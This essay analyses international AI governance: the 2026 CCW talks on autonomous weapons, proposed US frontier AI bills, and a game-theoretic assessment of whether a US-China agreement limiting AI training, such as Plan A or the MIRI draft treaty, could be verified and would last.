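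The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody objects. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that all 128 would accept a text would be about 28% (0.99¹²⁸). In reality, the likely objectors are well known, and they have the most advanced weapons.

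The rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it. But armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to find ranges and guide weapons, and autonomy is much more valuable to them than blinding lasers were.

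Supporters of a new protocol on autonomous weapons went into the Review Conference of November 2026 with a strong majority. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

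*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for such rules, so Løvold's judgments are not neutral, but the changes in wording are clear enough.

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
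| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had already held up the agenda on Monday. By Løvold's account, its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority kept offering weaker texts, hoping to win over Russia and the United States, and Russia raised the final objections. A state content with no agreement has a great advantage under this rule, because the others must keep making concessions or go home with nothing.

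The experts' group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and either choice will again need consensus. According to JURIST, the United States favoured voluntary norms during the conference, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted a binding instrument, regretted that there was no "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the result an achievement while accepting that one could see the glass as half empty. The president's description is fair, because states have never before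 had a mandate to draft an instrument on these weapons with a binding protocol as one possible outcome. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for much more than a drafting mandate.

### Leaving the forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States have done this before. When the CCW failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they signed it fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and some of the members with the most exposed borders withdrew in 2025.

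The UN General Assembly offers another way round a veto, because it can adopt a treaty by vote instead of by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly could not force any state to join. Russia never has, but China did in 2020, so a treaty that begins without the great powers may gain one later.

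A strong treaty on autonomous weapons would have to proceed without the leading producers, which would join only a weak one. It could still have some effect if it made banned weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies. But it would do little to stop Russia from using them in Ukraine, and Ukraine would be unlikely to renounce them first.

A narrow treaty might be easier to reach on a less military subject. Governments broadly agree that AI-generated images of child abuse are wrong, and a treaty could require them to criminalize producing such images and to help each other's police. Such a treaty would be worth having in itself, but diplomats would learn very little from it about how to restrain frontier AI.

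### American law as the first draft of a treaty

A country can also legislate first and negotiate later. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how far they go:

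- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

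None of the three is law, and each would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A statute would still be a large change from the current system, in which the administration relies on export controls and an unpublished framework. Other governments could read the statute and copy its rules.

A national law can lead to a treaty, as happened with bribery. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that European competitors could still pay bribes, and that some could deduct them from their taxes. In 1988 Congress asked the executive branch to seek an international agreement, and the OECD's anti-bribery convention entered into force in 1999. American industry had supported an ozone treaty for a similar reason.

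The same could happen with AI. Suppose that the United States, the EU and Japan each required a safety test before release. Developers would have to pass three slightly different tests and would ask the governments to accept each other's results. Regulators would first need to agree on common definitions and methods, then sign a mutual recognition agreement. That agreement could bind them to keep their tests at a certain standard, and other countries could join if their testers were good enough.

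A statute would also make it easier for the United States to join a treaty. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without a Senate vote, because the government could carry out its duties under existing law. A president could join an AI agreement in the same way if Congress had already passed the necessary rules. The treaty would require little of the United States beyond what it was already doing, but it would oblige other countries to do the same and make later backsliding a breach.

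Slowness is a serious difficulty. The bribery law took 22 years to lead to a treaty in force, and at that pace an American AI law passed in 2027 would do so in 2049. Regulators might move faster this time because only a few countries have frontier developers. But China is one of them, and a developer there would feel little pressure from an American licensing law if it could not sell in the United States anyway.

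American law could even reduce the demand for a treaty. Leicht points out that Washington could use its own institutions to change how companies develop or release AI, and would need very little from anyone else. That was less true of bribery, because American companies were losing contracts to foreign competitors whom American law did not reach.

### Can states agree before the harm is done?

Many prominent people think governments should negotiate a treaty now. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and his co-author regard technology executives' warnings as reason enough for urgent legal efforts (Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*). In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called at the UN General Assembly for governments to agree on global red lines by the end of 2026. The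 signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Guterres has wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Pope Leo XIV has urged quick action on them.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors go much further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes that states prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years.

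Leicht thinks most of this effort is misdirected because it assumes that clever drafting could solve the problem of international governance. In his view, no major power wants it solved. Any enforceable treaty would require the United States and China to expose secrets they increasingly guard, such as model weights and training methods. Middle powers have no leverage because their governments know and care less about AI than the American and Chinese governments they would want to restrain.

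Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht points to their response to the American plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that a government that understood the stakes would have fought hard over its tier, and hardly any did. This is suggestive, though some governments may have complained in private or expected the plan to fail.

His best argument is that officials' ideas about AI change while they negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. Then AI became a matter of economic policy and national prestige, ministers took over from specialists, and the specialists' compromises lost much of their value. A treaty that diplomats started in response to deepfakes could meet the same problem once their leaders began to worry about jobs or military power.

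Leicht expects narrow agreements that respond to events, such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks or an arms race that has become too expensive. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Reasonable arguments had failed to stop the naval arms race, but the great naval powers signed the treaty when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships and the United States had little need to.

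States have occasionally acted before harm occurred. They restricted CFCs before the science was settled and banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union both joined a treaty that forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither had stationed any. All these rules were fairly easy for the states that accepted them to follow, or quickly became so. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading powers to give up what some of their officials regard as the most valuable technology in the world, so these precedents support Miotti's case less than they support a duty to report accidents.

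Leicht's distinction between preventive and reactive agreements is blurry, however. His model of a reactive agreement is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although Iran had no bomb and he admits that the deal was preventive. He calls it reactive because everybody already knew what nuclear weapons could do. By that standard, a treaty on AI-assisted hacking might already count as reactive, since models with exceptional hacking abilities alarmed the American government in 2026. He also wrote before that year's summits, where the two powers he considers most reluctant at least showed that they are willing to discuss the subject.

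The two camps would prepare in partly similar ways. Leicht wants short, modular proposals that a leader could adopt at short notice in a crisis, much like the drafts that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. He also wants more officials in countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar to understand AI, because a crisis summit may need them as hosts and mediators. A campaigner for a full treaty could support both. The two camps would disagree about whether a government that is willing to negotiate today should start. Koh and Walton would want it to, while Leicht would worry that its diplomats might spend years on a text that the next unexpected development in AI made irrelevant.

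## Would an agreement between the United States and China last?

The understandings the two governments reached in 2026 do not limit frontier AI, so there is no limit yet for either side to break. If they did agree on one, each would be tempted to keep training in secret while the other held back. The forecasters who have planned such a deal in the most detail reportedly give it only about an even chance of still working after ten years. How long it lasted would depend a good deal on how quickly each side could detect the other's cheating and how much the cheater could gain before being caught.

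### When does cheating pay?

Game theorists would treat the deal as a repeated game. Suppose each government either complies or races in every period. Each gets 3 points if both comply and 1 if both race. If one secretly races while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but the ranking of outcomes fits governments that fear a race and would still like to win one. In a single round, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both race and get 1. Repetition changes this, because a government that cheats today can expect its partner to stop complying later.

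Let δ (delta) be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* periods and both sides then race for good, the two courses are worth:

- Complying for ever: 3/(1 − δ)
- Cheating from now on: [5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which rearranges to δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a country that cheats gains in each period before anyone notices, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once they do.

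If the other side detects cheating after one period, a government will keep the deal only if δ, the value it places on the next period relative to this one, is at least 0.5. Even a fairly impatient government would meet that threshold. If detection takes four periods, δ has to be at least 0.84, so slow detection narrows the range of governments that would comply. With periods of a year, a government that valued next year at 80% of this year would comply if it expected to be caught within three years, but would cheat if it expected detection to take four.

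Fast AI progress makes cheating more tempting for the same detection delay. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Faisal reported for METR's time horizon, a year of undetected work could cover more than three doublings, compared with half a doubling if each took two years. A hidden project would have fewer chips and move more slowly, but faster progress would still raise the payoff from cheating, which the model sets at 5. If that payoff were 9, the condition would become δᵏ ≥ 0.75, and a four-period delay would require δ of at least 0.93.

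A decisive prize makes cheating even harder to deter, because the threat of future punishment only works if the other side will still be able to punish. Suppose the first government to build superintelligence could disarm its rival or dictate terms to it. A government that cheated and built it before anyone noticed would never face the second phase of the game, so no value of δ would be high enough to deter it. The complying side would know this too, and might start racing on mere suspicion. The model leaves this out by assuming that each side trusts the other until it has proof of cheating.

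Barrett's self-enforcing agreements stay small because countries can benefit without joining. The main threat to an agreement between two rivals, such as the United States and China, is that either could break it secretly and gain a great deal by doing so.

### Three designs

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, tells the story of a deal year by year up to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, had released the full draft text of an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) addresses when the limits should be relaxed,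 a question that such proposals tend to neglect. None of these three proposals is evidence that either government would sign.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties** | Declare computing power and pause new training, then publish nearly all AI research and keep under a rising capability ceiling | No training above 10²⁴ operations, permission needed above 10²², no research towards superintelligence | No training above a set amount of computing power |
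| **Members** | The United States and China, then most of the world | The United States and China lead, and aim to bring in every country | NATO members and China, with some weaker AI states outside |
| **Checking** | Public declarations, mutual inspection, monitoring devices in data centres | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | Relies on methods that other researchers have proposed |
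| **How it ends** | Regulators loosen the limits once AI has proved trustworthy, in 2040 in the story | When superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly after decades | After a fixed term, on conditions set by a new organisation, with early exit in extraordinary circumstances |

In Plan A, an American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race. Most of the detail below comes from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary by a consultant who checked it against the original in October. Companies that have bought chips equivalent in computing power to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s declare them first, and within a year the declarations cover anyone holding the equivalent of more than about 2,800. New training stops for roughly the first year, but companies can keep running their existing models.

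Training resumes in 2030 under a body called the Consortium. Nearly all AI research becomes public, so that rival companies and foreign auditors can see how each model is made. The Consortium also steers progress towards bigger training runs instead of better algorithms, because governments can't recall a leaked algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. In 2035 AI systems match top human experts, and the parties pause again and spend about five years using those systems to work on alignment.

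This is meant to make compliance worth more than 3. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate and that the resulting models would be available everywhere. If compliance were worth 4, the threshold in the game would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a government facing a four-period detection delay would keep the deal if its δ was at least 0.71.

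Plan A might not be a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, compares it to how American and Soviet staffs worked together in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side constantly in touch, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the result. This arrangement could be very effective while both leaders wanted it, but it could leave neither state with a legal duty to continue if either leader stopped wanting it.

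The MIRI draft is stricter and more formal. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it, so that as few parties as possible have a say in changing the rules. Scher and colleagues set the ban on training at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored building, a rule that tries to rule out large violations but leaves room for small ones. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 of them would need around five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²².

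It also restricts research, since better algorithms would let a developer do more with the same chips. These limits would be hard to enforce and hard to accept. Chips take up space and use electricity, but an idea for a training method may exist only in a few people's heads, so the checks include interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain some new means of repression.

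A deal between only the United States and China would not be enough. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Finke assumes less, since in his version nobody can remotely switch off another party's chips. A state that broke the agreement would therefore mainly damage its own reputation. His limit also would not pause AI development, because models below it would keep improving.

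### How should such an agreement end?

In a repeated game, a known end date undermines an agreement. If both sides know that the deal ends after year ten, neither can be punished later for cheating in year ten, so both cheat. Neither then has a reason to comply in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments don't reason so mechanically, and New START held for years with an end date, but it still matters whether the parties expect renewal.

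Finke looked at eight existing agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the aim has been met. This is a gap for AI because most supporters of a limit want to lift it eventually.

He judges possible conditions by four standards: whether they track the real risk, how much sovereignty they leave to states, whether everyone can tell when they are met, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. He gives the most weight to tracking the risk and the least to precedent. The standards conflict. For example, a fixed end date is perfectly clear, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the last year buying chips and lobbying. A panel of experts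 might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it about which dangers count or how cautious to be, and they would see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

His recommendation combines the two. States would agree on a fixed period and, at the start, set up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit afterwards. The procedure is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to people who have not yet been appointed.

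Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months, so a longer notice period could keep members bound by the agreement while the outsider overtook them. Four months is short but not unusual, since 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods no longer than that. A legal way out also removes one reason to cheat secretly, and a state that announces its departure gives its rival time to respond.

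In Plan A, the parties prepare for a breakdown by deciding in advance what will happen to the chips. The researcher Tom Davidson uses the term "dry tinder" for the worry that a slow decade would leave the world with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo accepts this, and told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal failed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go correspondingly faster. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's writers, also supports building more computing power only if the parties first take steps to make it easier to control after a breakdown.

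The proposed step is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips rather than let the rival take them. In the game, this lowers the payoff of racing after a breach. But Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable assets can also start a crisis. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to move might seize or destroy the chips first. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack do not create this pressure to act first.

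The AI Futures Project thinks a complete halt might well collapse within about ten years. *Executive summary*, by the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, quotes the project's reasoning that a race should restart, if it must, "sooner under good conditions, than later during a chaotic race". Under Plan A, the parties would at least have gained some years of AI-assisted safety research by then. Supporters of a halt reply that "no new training" is easy to understand and police, whereas a rising ceiling requires regulators to make fine judgments every year. MIRI's Nate Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

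A halt looks easier to check, but it may not be easier to maintain, because the party that felt safest would be giving up more each year.

### Could each side check the other?

All the designs rely on large training runs being hard to hide. A few factories make the specialised chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Verification would generally involve owners declaring their data centres, inspectors visiting them, and officials tracking chips from the factory to the building where they run. Monitoring devices could then show whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

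In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify AI agreements but expects a mixture of technical and political barriers for some activities. The hardest to verify would be detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because states would be unlikely to let foreigners examine the software. This is consistent with what happened in the talks on autonomous weapons, and it suggests that a limit on training would be easier to check than most limits on military use. But a limit on training would leave open what to do about AI weapons. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project has not decided whether the United States and China should agree to limit AI superweapons. If they did, a country that cheated could gain a military advantage, but without a limit they might have an arms race despite their agreement.

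The technology to monitor an agreement is not ready. Alexander says it would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is more pessimistic and reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Scher and colleagues plan to start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and later move to tamper-resistant features in the chips. Money is a smaller problem. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

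No system would find every chip. In Plan A, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, while Alexander gives 1.5%. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a takeoff that took a leading company one year would take a secret project with a hundredth of its computing power about 36 years (6²), with a range of 12 to 64. This is a rough extrapolation, but it agrees with Alexander's report that the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade.

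A stolen model would shorten the time needed to reach superintelligence. In the project's default timeline, superintelligence arrives just two months after AI that outperforms the top human experts. Even at one thirty-sixth of that speed, the step would take six years. The group says it does not know how soon governments could tell whether theft is preventable. It also advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because that would have the same effect as theft.

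Another critic, in a reply to the AI Futures Project's announcement, fears that researchers will find a learning algorithm so efficient that hidden chips would be enough to run it, and that everyone would get it under a plan requiring open research. Kokotajlo was willing to consider limits on what researchers may publish, but he thought such limits would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. If American and Chinese officials instead sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results secret, both governments would still have the algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Whether research is open or secret, the agreement seems unlikely to last long after such a discovery.

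Even with good monitoring, the parties would still have evidence to argue about. If inspectors found that a province had used more electricity than its declared chips could account for, somebody would have to decide whether that was an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. Friedman notes that the two governments would have to trust the declarations, the devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, so he doubts that the system is "trustless". The word is an exaggeration, although a system that requires trust in many separate things is still harder to cheat than one that relies on a promise.

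### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

People who propose an AI agreement nearly always cite nuclear arms control, in which enemies with plenty of reason to cheat accepted limits and inspections. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review of the plan, cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The reviewer thinks the proposal was not hopelessly far from success and that relations today are better than they were then. But the Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later.

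Finke argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed the risk of nuclear war was high. He recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would be similarly worried about AI, citing a 2023 statement on extinction risk that leading AI figures in both countries signed. But those signatories were scientists and executives, and neither government has behaved as though it agreed with them.

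Kokotajlo thinks AI gives the leading power more reason to hold back than nuclear weapons did. He considers it more likely than not that, under current conditions, a country's own advanced AI would turn on it, while its warheads are very unlikely to. A president might also use superintelligence to win a domestic power struggle, which isn't possible with a nuclear arsenal. In the game, both risks lower the payoffs for racing and cheating. But they only deter leaders who believe in them, and the second might appeal to a president who hoped to gain power at home.

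The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on timing. A nuclear power that discovers a few hidden warheads on the other side can still retaliate, so it can tolerate finding out late. With AI, it may not be able to if a short lead can become permanent. Inspectors can also learn less from counting AI chips than from counting missiles, because better software can make the same chips three times more capable in a year, and a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day.

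An agreement between only two countries may also be too narrow. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether human-level AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give many more people access to destructive capabilities. A deal between the United States and China is much better suited to the first danger than to the second.

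### Would either government want it?

Friedman's main objection is about who gains. Plan A appeals to China because Chinese companies would see American algorithms and have time to catch up, but he thinks these are the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection cannot solve this. Suppose the United States expects to win a race, so that racing is worth 2.5 to it instead of 1. The game's threshold for compliance then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Once racing is worth more than 3, complying is the worse choice even if cheating is detected immediately.

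The AI Futures Project answers that the deal should appeal to anyone who fears losing control of AI or a concentration of power, except those who would end up with the power. By this reasoning, China should prefer the deal because it is behind in AI. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still choose weaker AI that they control over stronger AI that foreigners inspect. The project has since asked for more research on how the Chinese Communist Party would respond, so it evidently does not consider the question settled.

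Mowshowitz answers the claim that America or China would never agree by pointing out that the American government's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. But a government that changes its mind quickly can also change it back, and a deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

American law is another obstacle. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs Senate approval. Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the United States can direct its industry the way China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as the United States. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose the deal strongly, and lists American domestic governance among the parts it is least sure of.

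Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved towards their critics on this question. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American work, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Hamamoto reports that the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Starting with domestic regulation would be more durable, because the next president would find it harder to drop a law passed by Congress than a private understanding between leaders.

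Other countries would want something in return for taking part. A single Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and most of the factories are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Friedman says the project has described worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy", but expects hard bargaining over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Under the plan, other states would receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but almost no voting power. Scher and colleagues propose adding sanctions against countries that stay out.

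The choice of Canada and Mongolia is the least convincing part of the plan. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because the United States could easily invade. Mowshowitz does not think this would be especially difficult if the economics worked. The rest of the plan does not depend on those two countries, but it needs some way to keep a breakdown of the agreement from leading to a faster race.

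### How long would it last?

Hamamoto reports that five of Plan A's six authors have estimated the chance of it happening, and their estimates range from 3% to 15%. The same five consider a nearly unrestrained race the most likely course, at 25% to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox report 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

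Friedman reports a second estimate, from the project's own analysis, that an agreement would have roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That leaves about a 52% chance that it lasts ten years in good order. If the risk is the same every year, the agreement has about a 6.3% chance of failing each year and about a 27% chance (0.52 × 0.52) of surviving twenty years.

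The plan has an estimated 3% to 15% chance of being adopted and, if adopted, an estimated 52% chance of still working a decade later. The probability that both happen is therefore about 2% to 8%.

The yearly risk is probably not constant. Eli Lifland, another author, has put the risk at roughly 35% to 40% within the first five years, with wide error bars. If the risk over ten years is 48%, a deal that survived the first five would face a risk of only 13% to 20% in the second five. It would then be fairly robust, and if the lower risk continued, a new deal's chance of lasting twenty years would rise to between 33% and 39%. A falling risk is plausible because in the first years governments would be relying on untested equipment and on leaders who had only just stopped racing.

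Lifland attributes about half of his figure to the deal dissolving and half to it remaining in place but losing its effect. If the ten-year estimate divides the same way, about a quarter of such agreements would have dissolved after a decade and another quarter would exist mainly on paper, like Gray's zombie organisations.

All these figures come from people who want the plan to succeed and who know more about AI than about diplomacy, as they say themselves. They have also asked for a more serious study of how often past agreements declined. Nobody has the data to show that 48% is a better estimate than 30% or 70%.

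The deal could end sooner if the governments expect it to fail. In the repeated game, a yearly risk that the agreement will break down for reasons other than cheating reduces the value of staying in it, so δ has to be multiplied by the yearly chance of survival. A government that values next year at 90% of this year (δ = 0.9) and expects no such breakdown would comply even if it could hide its cheating for six years. With a 6.3% yearly risk of breakdown, its effective δ falls to 0.84, and it would comply only if the other side could catch it within four years.
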